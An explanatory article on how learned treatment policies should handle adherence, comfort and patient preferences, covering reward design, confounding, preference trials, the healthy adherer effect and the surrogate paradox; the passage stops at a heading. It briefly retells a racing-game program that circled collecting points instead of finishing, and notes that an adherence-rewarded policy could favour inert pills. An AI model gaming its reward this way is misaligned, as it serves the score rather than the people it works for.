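# Adherence, health outcomes and patient preferences in the objectives of learned treatment policies

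## What is a learned treatment policy, and where do adherence and preferences come into it?

A treatment policy is a rule that turns the known facts about a patient into a recommended treatment. A learned treatment policy is one that a computer program derives from patient data, usually through reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which the program looks for the series of choices with the highest total numerical score. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (Zhao, 2026) reviews attempts to learn such policies for sepsis, mechanical ventilation, cancer treatment, blood-sugar control and phone prompts to exercise. Statisticians worked on the same problem before most of these systems existed, and they call a sequence of such rules a dynamic treatment regime.

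A learned treatment policy gives advice, and patients follow only some of it. NICE, which writes clinical guidance for the health service in England, estimates that between a third and a half of medicines for long-term conditions are not taken as recommended. How a treatment feels and what the patient wants from it may help predict which advice the patient won't follow. Anyone who builds a policy therefore has to decide whether to give it that information, whether to score it on adherence or on health outcomes, and whether the score should count the patient's preferences for their own sake.

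### One patient, every three months

Suppose a woman with type 2 diabetes visits a clinic every three months. The clinic has her latest blood tests, her blood pressure, her medication list and anything she reports about the time since her last visit. The state, $s$, is the part of this information that the policy may use. The actions, $a$, are the options at each visit (change nothing, raise the dose, add a second drug, switch to a weekly injection). The policy, $\pi(a \mid s)$, gives the probability of recommending each action in each state.

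The program receives a reward, $r$, after each decision, and training makes this number as large as possible. In *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, Riachi, Mamdani and colleagues (2021) describe the reward as representing the task that the designers want the program to perform. They retell a well-known case in which the reward did not match the task. The designers of a racing-game program wanted it to win but rewarded it for collecting points. The program found a place where the targets kept reappearing and drove in circles there, never finishing the race.

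Training aims at the total reward over the whole course of treatment, with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. This total is the return:

$$G = \sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^{t} r_t$$

Suppose the diabetic patient's policy earns 1 for each quarter in which her blood sugar stays within target and 0 otherwise. One drug works at once and then fades, giving rewards of 1, 1, 0, 0 over four visits. Another takes a quarter to work and then holds, giving 0, 1, 1, 1. With $\gamma = 0.95$, the first drug returns 1.95 and the second about 2.71. With $\gamma = 0.7$, the first returns 1.70 and the second about 1.53, so the faster drug has the higher return. Choosing the discount factor therefore means judging how much her health next year counts relative to her health now.

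Nobody knows in advance how a given patient will respond, so what training maximises is the expected return, the average over the courses her illness might take. Many algorithms get there by estimating a quantity called $Q(s,a)$, the expected return from recommending $a$ in state $s$ and choosing as well as possible at every later visit. For the best policy it satisfies

$$Q^{*}(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\big[\max_{a'} Q^{*}(s',a')\big]$$

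where $s'$ is the state at the next visit. In words, the worth of today's recommendation is today's reward plus the discounted worth of the best recommendation available in three months' time. The policy then recommends whichever action has the highest $Q$.

The equation only works if the state holds enough to predict what comes next. Riachi and colleagues describe an experiment in which Michael Oberst and David Sontag built a simple simulator of sepsis patients, then hid the patients' glucose levels and diabetes status from the learning program. The resulting policy advised stopping treatment for one patient whose glucose was dangerously low, because every vital sign it had access to was normal. The policy scored highly on the usual methods of estimating a policy's worth from records, but it did badly when the experimenters ran it in the simulator.

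Training data can come from past records or from live interaction. With records, the program works through stored patient histories, each a sequence of states, treatments and results, and adjusts its estimates of $Q$ as it goes. It can learn a policy that differs from the doctors' choices, but it cannot try out treatments itself. If no doctor ever chose a treatment for a particular kind of patient, the estimate is guesswork and tends to be too high. In live learning, the program varies its recommendations and observes the results. Zhao finds that most work in healthcare uses records, since experimenting on patients with an untested drug policy is unacceptable. The exceptions are mostly phone-based programmes, where a badly timed message does little harm and researchers can repeatedly randomise the same person's messages.

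### Recommended, taken, better

A doctor recommending a treatment, the patient taking it, and her health changing are three separate events. The records used to train a policy often contain good data on what was recommended, patchy data on how the patient's health changed, and almost nothing on whether she took the treatment. Zhao points out that an "action" in a health record may be an order, with no sign of whether anyone delivered the treatment.

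The gap between the treatment prescribed and the treatment taken is usually small in intensive care, where a nurse sets up the drip, but it can be wide when a patient goes home with a prescription. *Medication nonadherence* (Chapman and Chan, 2025) cites a review of 33 studies which estimated that 17% of patients with one of six long-term conditions never collected a newly prescribed medicine. The figure was 10% in diabetes and 25% in osteoporosis. Patients may also collect a medicine and not take it, as the unopened packets returned to Dutch pharmacies show. Asking patients what they took helps only somewhat. In an American study of drugs that prevent HIV infection, urine tests contradicted 12% to 15% of the people who reported taking every dose.

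If the diabetic patient's record shows a new drug in January and the same high blood sugar in April, the learning program cannot tell whether the drug does not work for her or she has not taken it. The two cases call for different advice. A program that assumes every prescribed drug is taken will underrate the drug when patients do not take it, and may move on to a stronger one. It has estimated the value of recommending the drug, which includes the chance that she does not take it, and this can differ a good deal from the value of taking it.

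Adherence is the extent to which a patient does what the clinician recommended. Vrijens, De Geest and colleagues (2012), in *A new taxonomy for describing and defining adherence to medications*, split it into initiation (taking the first dose), implementation (how closely the doses match the prescription while treatment lasts) and discontinuation. These stages matter because the same percentage can describe very different behaviour. A patient who takes every tablet for five weeks and then stops has 50% adherence over ten weeks, as does one who takes a tablet every other day, but the drug acts differently on their bodies. In one study that Chapman and Chan report, lung cancer patients took an estimated 98% of doses at the start, but nearly half had stopped taking the drug by about two months. *Long-term patterns of adherence to medication therapy among patients* found that, for type 2 diabetes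 in Denmark, failure to start treatment contributed more to overall nonadherence than either missed doses or early stopping.

### Compliance, adherence, concordance

Adherence used to be called compliance, and the change of word reflects an argument about who decides. Doctors have long blamed patients for not taking their medicine. Vrijens and colleagues trace this complaint to Hippocrates, and note that in 1882 Robert Koch called tuberculosis patients who did not follow treatment "vicious consumptives". Modern research on adherence began at McMaster University in Canada in the 1970s. In 1976 David Sackett and Brian Haynes defined compliance as the extent to which the patient's behaviour coincides with the clinical prescription, and one version of their definition added "regardless of how the latter was generated". That clause makes the definition easy to apply, and would let it cover an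 algorithm's prescription as well as a doctor's.

*Concordance, adherence and compliance in medicine taking* (Horne, Weinman and colleagues, 2005), a review for Britain's National Health Service, found that the word "compliance" was falling out of use because it implies that the patient has no part in the decision. On that view, the clinician gives instructions and the patient carries them out, so a missed dose looks like incompetence or misbehaviour. The term "adherence" was meant to remove the blame. The World Health Organization's 2003 definition compares the patient's behaviour with *agreed* recommendations, which leaves the patient free to refuse.

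Concordance goes further. A working group of the Royal Pharmaceutical Society of Great Britain introduced the term in 1995 for an agreement that the patient and professional negotiate. In a later definition, the professional recognises "the primacy of the patient's decisions" about taking the medicine. Concordance describes a consultation between two people, so a patient cannot be "70% concordant". Some researchers still use it as a synonym for adherence, which Horne's team consider a mistake. Chapman and Chan judge that the term was never widely adopted. *Adherence to Oral Nutritional Supplements*, a review of studies since 2000, found that "compliance" was still common, especially in clinical trials.

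I think the most useful explanation of the confusion is in the review for the health service, published by its commissioning body, NCCSDO. The review says that people want one word both to describe what patients do with their medicine and to define what good medicine-taking would be.

"Compliance" describes whether patients follow a prescription, but not whether following it is good for them, so people read it as if more were always better. Horne and colleagues recommend "adherence" for the behaviour, but add that it is not always good, because the prescription may be wrong for the patient or out of date. Learned policies have a further problem, because a clinic's database holds prescriptions and refills but rarely records whether the patient agreed to the plan. Vrijens and colleagues make the same complaint about the 2003 definition, which requires measuring agreement as well as behaviour.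 A program trained on such data can predict only compliance in the 1976 sense, whichever word its designers use. The two words can be used as synonyms, provided nobody takes a high figure as proof that the patient consented or that the drug helped.

### Comfort, stated preference and health

Comfort is how a treatment feels to the person receiving it. The diabetic patient might feel nauseous after each tablet, or sore where the needle goes in. A stated preference is what she says she wants, such as no injections or as few tablets as possible. A health outcome is what happens to her health, including whether she survives, what symptoms she has, and whether her kidneys or eyesight deteriorate.

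These can easily differ. She may feel fine on a drug that does nothing for her, or ask for the injection although it hurts, because she fears going blind more than she minds the needle. Researchers can also record them separately. *Longitudinal analysis of safety and medication adherence of patients*, a study of a support programme for people taking the multiple sclerosis drug fingolimod, collected patients' own ratings of discomfort and a separate measure of whether they took their doses. Comfort and health are harder to separate, since bad nausea is a symptom and could also count as a health outcome.

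A patient's behaviour is a poor guide to her preferences. Horne and colleagues distinguish intentional nonadherence, which comes from a patient's beliefs and worries about the treatment, from unintentional nonadherence, which comes from causes like forgetfulness, stiff fingers or the cost of the medicine. If the diabetic patient misses a run of doses, she may dislike the drug or be unable to afford it. Only the dislike has much to do with what she wants, and a program that infers her preferences from her refills will confuse the two.

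### The passage that poses the problem

Riachi and colleagues discuss patient preferences in their survey when considering how doctors might check a learned policy before relying on it. They note that a patient's social position, age or gender can sway a doctor's choice for non-medical reasons. They warn that comfort and preferences can also lead to poor treatment, as when a doctor under pressure prescribes an antibiotic that the patient does not need. A designer could leave all these factors out of the state. However, Riachi and colleagues add that if a patient's comfort "is correlated with compliance", it may be beneficial to consider the patient's preferences when suggesting a treatment.

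The condition is plausible. Chapman and Chan cite a review of breast cancer treatment in which most of the studies found that patients with more adverse effects were more likely to stop. But the suggestion's premise is about comfort while its conclusion is about preferences, and it doesn't specify what the benefit would be. It combines three questions, which the example of the diabetic patient's nausea can separate.

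Suppose the designers of a policy include a patient's nausea in the state, the information the policy can observe, but reward the policy only for her long-term health. The policy may then avoid a drug that makes her sick because she will probably stop taking it. Her nausea helps predict her health but does not itself count in the reward. If she were certain to take every tablet and the nausea did not affect her later health, the policy would recommend the drug even though it made her sick.

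A policy's recommendations depend on what it is rewarded for. If the state stays the same but the policy is rewarded for doses taken, the best recommendation is whatever the patient will find easiest to swallow, and an inert pill would score very well. Zhao warns more generally that using adherence as a reward can ignore whether the treatment is beneficial. A designer cannot use the correlation between comfort and compliance to decide which of these rewards to choose.

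The designers could also subtract something from the reward for each week of nausea, whether or not she keeps taking the drug. They would then have to decide how much nausea is acceptable for a given reduction in blood sugar. Medical records alone can't settle that, because the answer depends on what matters to her. The weight might come from the patient, her doctor, the health service that pays, or an engineer who had to enter some value. Zhao argues that such weights embed judgements about severity and trade-offs, and asks designers to document who chose the objective and whose outcomes count.

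## If comfort predicts compliance, should the policy be allowed to see it?

A policy rewarded only for health can still use a patient's nausea to predict whether she will take a drug. Simple algebra gives the size of the benefit.

### The value of a recommendation

Consider a patient with characteristics $x$ and a treatment $a$. Write $p(x,a)$ for the probability that she takes the treatment when the policy recommends it, and $g(x,a)$ for the improvement in her health if she does, compared with no treatment. With probability $p$ she gains $g$, and otherwise she gains nothing, so the expected gain from the recommendation is

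$$V(x,a) = p(x,a)\cdot g(x,a)$$

Here $g$ is the gain from taking the treatment and $V$ is the gain from recommending it, both compared with no treatment. Rahier, Héliou and colleagues (2020) prove this result for randomly assigned prescriptions in *Individual Treatment Prescription Effect Estimation in a Low Compliance Setting*. They work for the advertising company Criteo, and their proof also covers advertising, where the prescription is a bid for advertising space and the "patient" takes the treatment if the advert appears.

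The formula depends on several assumptions. A recommendation that the patient ignores must have no effect on her health, and she must be unable to get the treatment without a recommendation. Among patients with the same $x$, those who take the treatment must gain as much from it as the others would have. The formula also assumes that each patient takes either all of the treatment or none of it. For a patient who takes part of a course, *Policy Learning with Observational Data* (Langevin, 2026) assumes that the benefit is proportional to the share she takes, which won't be true of every drug.

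Suppose drug X gives 10 points of health to anyone who takes it, and drug Y gives 6. X bothers half the patients, who take it 40% of the time. The other half take it 80% of the time, and everyone takes Y 90% of the time.

A policy that can't see comfort has only the average adherence rate for X, which is 60%. It compares 0.6 × 10 = 6.0 for X with 0.9 × 6 = 5.4 for Y, and recommends X to everyone. A policy that sees comfort can make this comparison separately for each half of the patients. For those whom X bothers, X is worth 4.0 and Y is worth 5.4, so it recommends Y. For the rest, X is worth 8.0, so it recommends X. This raises the average gain from 6.0 to 6.7.

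If the designers reward the policy for adherence, it recommends Y to everyone, because adherence to Y is 90% in both halves of the patients, while adherence to the other treatment is 40% in one half and 80% in the other. The average gain is then 5.4.

| What the policy sees | Reward | Recommendation | Adherence | Average health gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No comfort data | Health | X for everyone | 60% | 6.0 |
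| Comfort | Health | Y if X bothers the patient, otherwise X | 85% | 6.7 |
| No comfort data | Adherence | Y for everyone | 90% | 5.4 |
| Comfort | Adherence | Y for everyone | 90% | 5.4 |

The policy that observes comfort and is trained to maximize adherence has the highest adherence in the table, but it produces worse health outcomes than the policy that observes nothing and is trained to maximize health. The state and the reward are separate design choices, so a correlation between comfort and compliance is a reason to include comfort in the state but not a reason to reward compliance.

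The policy also needs an estimate of how comfort changes $p$. If it has comfort data but assumes that every patient takes every drug, it will recommend X to everyone, just as it would without the data. *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* (2022) makes a similar adjustment for adherence in a series of decisions where the doctor may not follow the advice.

With accurate estimates and a reward for health, extra information can't lower the best achievable average:

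$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[\max_a V(x,a)\big] \;\ge\; \max_a \mathbb{E}_x\big[V(x,a)\big]$$

The left side picks the best treatment for each kind of patient, and the right side picks one treatment for all of them. In the example the two sides are 6.7 and 6.0. They are equal, and the comfort data add no value, when the data don't change anyone's recommendation. For instance, if the bothered patients took X 55% of the time, X would be worth 5.5 to them, slightly more than Y, and the policy would recommend X to everyone with or without the data.

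Langevin's study is a real case in which adherence data changed very few treatment choices. It used Canadian records of people with both HIV and hepatitis C to choose between three hepatitis drugs, and multiplied each drug's estimated effect by each patient's predicted adherence. With cost ignored and perfect adherence assumed, Mavyret was the best drug in 118 of 1,232 cases and Harvoni in the rest. With predicted adherence, the number for Mavyret rose to 122. The predictions could make little difference because more than 90% of treated patients finished the course, which lasts only eight or twelve weeks, and average adherence was about 97%. Comfort should matter more for treatments that many patients abandon, such as the lung cancer drug that nearly half had stopped taking by about two months.

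### When the formula fails

A recommendation can affect a patient who doesn't follow it. *Guidelines for estimating causal effects in pragmatic randomized trials* (2019) warns that assigning people to a treatment can change their outcomes by other routes, so the assignment may have an effect even when the treatment has none. For example, a patient prescribed X might stop her old tablets and then never start X. If $h$ is the effect of an ignored recommendation, the value of recommending becomes $p\,g + (1-p)\,h$. If $h$ is −1 for X, the bothered patients gain 4.0 − 0.6 = 3.4 from the recommendation, which makes it even more useful for the policy to identify them.

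Patients who take a treatment may also differ from those who don't in how much they benefit from it. A likely reason, according to Langevin, is that patients who respond well to a drug may have fewer side effects and so keep taking it. *Sensitivity analysis for constructing optimal regimes in the presence of treatment non-compliance* (2022) gives an example from addiction treatment, where people who don't feel ready for treatment may be rare among those who comply.

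In these cases the formula still works if $g$ is the gain among the patients who would take the drug, but using the average gain among all patients can give the wrong answer. Suppose the 40% of bothered patients who take X gain 15 points, and the other 60% would have gained only about 6.7. The average is still 10, so the policy still values X at 4.0 for this group and recommends Y. But recommending X would give the group an average gain of 0.4 × 15 = 6.0, more than the 5.4 from Y.

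Designers can't easily fix this by comparing patients who took the treatment with those who didn't, because the two groups in the records may differ in other ways that affect health. Rahier and colleagues have to assume that the data include everything that affects both taking the treatment and getting better. Comfort is plausibly one of these factors, since severe illness can make a drug harder to tolerate and recovery less likely. Adding it to $x$ makes the comparison fairer, though other factors may still be missing.

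### Preferences in past records

Preferences are also useful to a program that learns from records, even if they don't affect adherence. Patients' wishes influence which treatment doctors choose, and the patients who want a given treatment may also differ in how well they would do on any treatment. If they do, and the program has no access to those wishes, its estimate of the treatment's effect will include the effect of being the kind of patient who asks for it, a problem statisticians call confounding.

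Suppose an injection and a tablet work equally well. Half of the patients want the injection, and because they tend to look after themselves, they gain 8 points on either treatment. The other half want the tablet and gain 4 points on either. If doctors give patients the treatment they want 80% of the time, patients on the injection gain 7.2 points on average and patients on the tablet gain 4.8. The program then estimates a 2.4-point advantage for the injection that doesn't exist. If the records include which treatment each patient wanted, the program can compare patients who wanted the same one, and the advantage disappears.

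Riachi and colleagues describe the same error in programs that predict deaths from pneumonia. Hospitals are more likely to give intensive care to pneumonia patients who have asthma, so a program can learn that asthma lowers the risk of dying. Asthma appears in the records, but a patient's dislike of needles often doesn't, and a designer can't correct for it when it's missing.

Recording patients' preferences helps only if doctors sometimes went against them. Kido (2023), in *Incorporating Preferences Into Treatment Assignment Problems*, points out that if all patients choose freely, nobody who prefers one treatment receives the other, so the data can't show how those patients would have done on the treatment they didn't choose.

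A designer can correct for preferences during training without giving them to the finished policy, by estimating each treatment's effect separately among patients who wanted it and patients who didn't, then averaging the two. Langevin similarly used 146 variables to sort patients into groups, then fitted a much simpler decision tree, based on blood tests and liver stiffness, for use in clinics. Confounding is therefore a reason to collect preferences, but whether the policy should act on them depends on whether they predict adherence or benefit.

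### What a preference says about benefit

Stensrud, Laurendeau and Sarvet (2024), in *Optimal regimes for algorithm-assisted human decision-making*, study a rule that takes the decision-maker's intended choice as an input before making its own recommendation. Their main example is a doctor deciding whether to send someone to intensive care. They prove that the best rule using both the doctor's intended choice and the measured facts does at least as well, on average, as the best rule using the facts alone or leaving the choice to the doctor. It improves on the facts alone only when the doctor's choice reflects something relevant that is missing from the data, such as how ill the patient looks.

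The same reasoning applies when the patient would make the choice. But the treatment rule uses the patient's answer as evidence and doesn't have to follow it, and sometimes that evidence supports a treatment the patient doesn't want.

Suppose a clinic offers tablets or an exercise programme for back pain. The 60% of patients who want tablets are mostly inactive, and would gain 2 points from tablets and 5 from exercise. The 40% who want exercise are already active, and would gain 5 points from tablets and 3 from exercise. The average gain is 2.4 points if everyone gets the treatment they want and 5.0 if everyone gets the other one.

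Kido asks what happens when patients know the rule. A patient who wants tablets, and knows that asking for them will get her the exercise programme, can ask for exercise instead and get the tablets. If everyone does this, everyone gets what they wanted and the average falls back to 2.4. The clinic would do better to ignore preferences and recommend exercise to everyone, which gives an average of 4.2.

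Kido proves that this holds generally for two treatments, if patients report whatever gives them the best chance of their preferred one. When each group does better on the treatment it prefers, the best rule gives patients the treatment they prefer. Otherwise, the best rule gives everyone the treatment with the higher average benefit. A patient can't gain by lying in either case. The proof assumes that misreporting carries no penalty and that patients care only about which treatment they get. A patient who trusts her doctor, or who wants to get better more than she wants tablets, might tell the truth anyway.

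Reports of comfort raise the same problem. In the example of drugs X and Y, the policy recommends Y to anyone who says that X bothers them. Some patients who tolerate X well may prefer Y, perhaps because it means fewer tablets, and they can get it by complaining of nausea. Each patient who does this gains 5.4 points instead of 8.0. If more than about 54% of the unbothered patients do it, the average drops below the 6.0 that the blind policy achieved.

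### Trials that let patients choose

To find out whether preferences predict benefit, researchers need to know how patients do on treatments they would not have chosen. One design randomly assigns people to treatment A, to treatment B, or to a group that can choose either. According to *A scoping review on two-stage randomized preference trial*, which covers mental health and addiction, this design allows unbiased estimates of how preferences affect outcomes.

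Suppose patients assigned to tablets score 50 on average, patients assigned to talking therapy score 58, and patients given a free choice, 60% of whom pick therapy, score 56. The free-choice group differs from the tablet group only because 60% of its members had therapy, so therapy must have improved those members' scores by 6 / 0.6 = 10 points. By the same logic, therapy would have improved the scores of the 40% who chose tablets by (58 − 56) / 0.4 = 5 points. Preference predicts the size of the benefit here, but therapy is better for both groups. Whether to recommend therapy to people who want tablets depends on whether they would attend.

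The calculation assumes that choosing has no effect of its own, an assumption that Kido notes is often controversial. If patients do better simply because they could choose, the calculated treatment effect will wrongly include that benefit.

A cheaper method is to ask patients what they want and then randomise all of them. Their answers may be careless or untrue, since they don't affect which treatment the patients get. Kido proposes giving patients a better chance of getting the treatment they ask for, say 60% instead of 40%. This gives them a reason to answer truthfully, while some patients with each preference still get the other treatment. *Partially randomised patient preference trials as an alternative design* (Wasmann, Wijsman and colleagues, 2019) reviews a third design, which combines a randomised trial with a separate group whose treatment follows their preference. People in that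 group may differ from the randomised patients in unmeasured ways, so comparisons with them are weaker.

Many patients do have preferences. The scoping review cites a depression trial in which 59% of 145 patients preferred cognitive behavioural therapy and 22% preferred antidepressants. Strong preferences can distort an ordinary randomised trial. *A novel preference-informed complementary trial (PICT) design for clinical trial research* warns that patients who won't accept random allocation may never join, leaving an unrepresentative sample, and that those who get a treatment they don't want may drop out or switch.

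The largest body of evidence comes from trials that recorded patients' preferences and then randomised everyone. *Patients' preferences within randomised trials* (2008) pooled the individual records of 1,594 patients from eight trials of treatments for back, neck and shoulder pain. Patients who got their preferred treatment did better than patients with no preference, by 0.16 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.31). They also did better than patients who got the treatment they didn't want, by 0.15 standard deviations, but chance could explain that difference (95% confidence interval −0.04 to 0.34). Patients who got the unwanted treatment did no worse than those with no preference and were less likely to drop out of contact before the first follow-up, which does not fit well with the idea that disappointment makes patients leave.

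The patients in these trials knew which treatment they were getting and rated their own results, so some of the reported benefit may reflect how they filled in the questionnaire. A trial of two verruca treatments, freezing and salicylic acid, used outcomes reported by health professionals instead. *The effect of patients' preference on outcome* found no evidence in that trial that patients who got their preferred treatment had better results or adhered better. Verrucas and back pain are very different conditions, so the two findings don't contradict each other. Together they suggest that preferences are a weak predictor of benefit in these conditions. A designer should check whether preferences predict anything in the available data before building a policy around them.

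### Poverty, measurement error and explanation

Comfort may be a proxy for other predictors of adherence, such as housing. In Langevin's model of who finished hepatitis treatment, patients with a fixed address were about 14 percentage points more likely to finish, and patients who lived alone were about 8 points less likely. Asian and Métis patients were each nearly 6 points more likely to finish. Nine clinics were significantly above the baseline and three significantly below it, so some differences that seem to come from patients may come from their clinics. Patients who rated their quality of life higher were also more likely to finish. If people without a fixed address rate their lives lower, as seems likely, a program that had the rating but not the address would attribute part of the effect of homelessness to comfort.

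The remedy depends on why patients don't take the drug. Suppose the patients who take X only 40% of the time skip it because they can't afford it, not because it makes them nauseous. The policy gives them Y and they gain 5.4 points. If the clinic paid for X and they then took it as often as everyone else, they would gain 8.0. A policy that can only choose between drugs will never learn this, and in its data such patients will continue to do best on the weaker drug. Removing comfort from the state doesn't solve the problem, because missed refills and home addresses carry much of the same information. It helps more to record why patients stop and to include help with costs among the policy's possible actions. It is a separate question whether it's fair to offer someone a weaker drug because people like her tend not to take the better one.

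Comfort is also hard to measure. Suppose the records misclassify a share $e$ of the patients in each half, listing some as bothered when they aren't and others as not bothered when they are. A policy that treats the labels as correct gains $6.7 - 2e$ on average. When 35% of the labels are wrong, it does no better than the blind policy. A policy trained on the same faulty labels is safer, because it learns how unreliable they are. Once the error passes 35%, it recommends X to everyone and still gains 6.0. The danger is greatest when the errors change between training and use, for example because a new clinic asks about side effects differently. It is also serious when errors are more common in one group of patients, such as those who don't speak the doctor's language.

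Another objection is that information about comfort makes the policy harder to understand. Riachi and colleagues observe that some facts about a patient can influence a decision for both clinical and non-clinical reasons, so their role in a learned policy is difficult to interpret. Software that highlights the most influential facts may show that nausea mattered, but not why. A doctor who sees drug Y recommended over drug X can't tell whether the recommendation reflects a prediction that Y will work better or that the patient would stop taking X.

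Langevin's simpler decision tree is easier to follow than the full method, but it put about 20% of patients in the wrong group. Two patients got Mavyret under the tree, compared with 118 under the full method.

A simpler remedy is to show the two factors of $p \cdot g$ separately. The doctor would see that X is worth 10 points with a 40% chance that this patient takes it, and that Y is worth 6 points with a 90% chance. The patient can then correct the estimate of her own behaviour. If she would put up with the nausea for the stronger drug, and her chance of taking X is above 54%, X is the better recommendation.

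## Does raising adherence improve health?

If a drug helps a patient, the formula $V = p \cdot g$ implies that anything that makes her more likely to take it also raises her expected health. This is the main argument for rewarding a policy for adherence. A clinic can count refills within weeks, but it may wait years to find out whether a drug has prevented a heart attack. In patient records, people who take their medicine as prescribed tend to live longer than those who don't, but the drug may not be the reason, because people who reliably take a placebo also tend to live longer than those who don't.

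### Why adherent patients live longer

Between 1966 and 1969, the Coronary Drug Project recruited 8,341 men who had survived a heart attack and randomly assigned them to one of five drug treatments or a placebo. One of the drugs was clofibrate, which lowers fats in the blood. After five years, 18.2% of the clofibrate group and 19.4% of the placebo group had died, a difference that chance could explain. The drug looked much better when the investigators grouped the men assigned to it by how much they had taken. According to the James Lind Library's *Two main ways to analyze clinical trial data*, 15.0% of the men who took at least 80% of their clofibrate died, against 24.6% of those who took less.

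This is weak evidence that clofibrate worked for the men who took it, because adherence was also associated with lower mortality in the placebo group. There, 15.1% of men who took at least 80% of their pills died, compared with 28.2% of men who took less. A placebo is very unlikely to nearly halve the risk of dying, so the good and poor adherers must have differed in some other way. *A framework for the design, conduct and interpretation of randomised controlled trials* reports that about a third of the men in both the clofibrate and placebo groups were poor adherers.

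Researchers call this the healthy adherer effect. People who take tablets reliably may also eat better, exercise more and keep their appointments. Illness may also cause missed doses, as when a man with heart failure stops taking his tablets in the months before he dies. Side effects could explain why sicker men stopped taking clofibrate, but they can't easily explain the same pattern among men given a placebo. In the original analysis, adjusting for 40 characteristics recorded at the start of the trial barely changed the gap.

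A later trial of aspirin after a heart attack produced the same pattern. Among good adherers, 6.1% of the aspirin group and 5.1% of the placebo group died. Among poor adherers, the figures were 21.9% and 22.0%. *A meta-analysis of the association between adherence to drug therapy and mortality* (Simpson, Eurich and colleagues, 2006) combined 21 studies with 46,847 participants. Good adherers to a placebo had 44% lower odds of dying than poor adherers, and good adherers to a beneficial drug had 45% lower odds. Because the drugs in the second comparison did work, the similarity shows that comparing adherent and nonadherent patients is a very poor way to measure a drug's effect.

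The same analysis found that people who adhered well to a harmful drug had almost three times the odds of dying of those who adhered poorly, though this is based on only two trials and 53 deaths. *Why is greater medication adherence associated with better outcomes* cites a study in which adherent patients had fewer road and workplace accidents. Careful people are probably more likely both to take their tablets on time and to avoid accidents, since taking tablets on time doesn't itself improve someone's driving.

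### Adjusting for illness during the trial

In 2016, Harvard epidemiologists Eleanor Murray and Miguel Hernán reported that newer statistical methods cut the mortality gap between adherers and non-adherers in the Coronary Drug Project's placebo group from 10.9 percentage points to 2.5. Their result challenged the view, held by many researchers for decades, that the trial proved no statistical adjustment could remove the healthy adherer effect. In *Improved adherence adjustment in the Coronary Drug Project* (2018), they repeated the analysis with a better method of accounting for when each man died.

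A man who was fairly well when he joined might develop heart failure in his third year, stop taking his pills and die. Data from his first visit wouldn't include the heart failure. The trial's doctors had examined the men every four months, so Murray and Hernán could adjust for what happened to each man during the trial. They used inverse-probability weighting, which gives extra weight to people whose behaviour was unusual for someone in their condition.

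Suppose 100 men are getting worse and have a 30% chance of dying, while another 100 are stable and have a 10% chance. All are given placebo pills, which do nothing. Forty of the worsening men and 80 of the stable men keep taking them. The death rate is then 20 in 120, or 17%, among men who keep taking the pills and 20 in 80, or 25%, among men who stop. To correct for the difference in health between these groups, a statistician counts each worsening man who kept taking the pills as 2.5 men and each stable one as 1.25, so that together they represent all 200. She weights the men who stopped so that they represent all 200 too. Both death rates are then 20%, and the placebo no longer appears to help.

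In Murray and Hernán's main analysis, the difference between men who always took at least 80% of their placebo and men who never did was 0.01 percentage points. Other versions of the analysis gave differences between −0.7 and 4.5 points. These results suggest that most of the healthy adherer effect was confounding that good data can remove. But the 95% confidence interval for the main estimate ran from −12.2 to 13.2 points, so a sizeable gap could remain. The adjustment also relied on dozens of measurements, most of them repeated at every visit, and few clinic databases have comparable data.

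### What a program would learn from these records

In the Coronary Drug Project's placebo group, mortality was 13.1 percentage points lower among men who took most of their pills than among those who didn't. A program that learned from this group and treated the association as causal would predict 1.3 fewer deaths per hundred men if reminders moved ten of them from poor to good adherence. The reminders would actually prevent none. If the program could choose between sending reminders and doing something useful, such as checking on men whose hearts were getting worse, it might well choose the reminders.

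The error is harder to spot when the drug works. *The effect of adherence to statin therapy on cardiovascular mortality* estimated from patient records that full adherence to statins, which lower cholesterol, cut the rate of cardiovascular death by 30%. A review of randomised trials estimated a 17% reduction in fatal cardiovascular events. The two confidence intervals overlap, and trial results understate the effect of taking a drug because some participants don't take it. Still, the healthy adherer effect would also produce a difference in this direction.

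The way a database summarises adherence can change the answer. *Does the association between adherence to statin medications and mortality depend on the method of measurement* compared two methods in about 9,000 people. With a single adherence score for the whole period, good adherers had about the same risk of death as everyone else (hazard ratio 0.97). With scores updated over time, they had a 25% lower risk. One possible reason is that people who are dying stop collecting preventive drugs, which lowers their updated scores before death. A learning program would produce quite different policies depending on which version it was given.

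The safest comparison groups patients by the treatment recommended to them, regardless of what they took. In a 1941 report on a whooping cough vaccine, Joseph Bell compared all the children he had selected for vaccination with all those he had not, whether or not they were vaccinated. Statisticians now call this an intention-to-treat analysis. It estimates the value of recommending a treatment under the conditions of the trial. Learning a policy from recommendations and later health, with adherence left out of the reward, involves the same kind of comparison. The comparison is still valid only if the patients who got different recommendations are alike in other respects.

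### The surrogate paradox

A surrogate is a measure that stands in for the outcome of interest. Adherence would be a surrogate for health if a designer used it as a proxy reward. A programme may fail to improve health even if it raises adherence and adherence is associated with better health. Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox.

Suppose 100 patients have a prescription for a blood-pressure drug. Sixty are robust, with a health score of 70, which the drug raises by 5 points. The other 40 are frail, with a score of 40, and the drug makes them dizzy and prone to falls, which lowers their score by 10 points. All the robust patients take it, as do 10 of the frail ones.

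| | Before the programme | After the programme |
|---|---|---|
| Patients taking the drug | 70 | 90 |
| Average health of patients taking it | 68.6 | 60 |
| Average health of patients not taking it | 40 | 40 |
| Average health of all patients | 60 | 58 |

The programme persuades another 20 frail patients to take the drug. Adherence rises from 70% to 90%, and both before and after the programme, the patients who take the drug are much healthier than those who don't. Yet average health falls by 2 points, because the drug harms the patients who started taking it. A policy rewarded for adherence would repeat the programme.

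A short formula covers this case and most of the trials below. If a programme gets a share $\Delta p$ of patients to start or keep taking a drug, and doesn't cause anyone else to stop, the average change in health is

$$\Delta H = \Delta p \cdot g_m + d$$

where $g_m$ is the average gain from the drug among the patients whose behaviour changed, and $d$ is any effect of the programme that has nothing to do with taking the drug. In the example, $\Delta p$ is 0.2, $g_m$ is −10 and $d$ is 0, which gives −2. The correlation between adherence and health appears nowhere in the formula.

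This problem has also occurred with other surrogates in medicine. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats, which doctors had associated with sudden death. The drugs increased the number of deaths, and the investigators stopped the trial early. It is also one of the two trials on which Simpson and colleagues based their finding about adherence to harmful drugs.

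### Patients who stop for a reason

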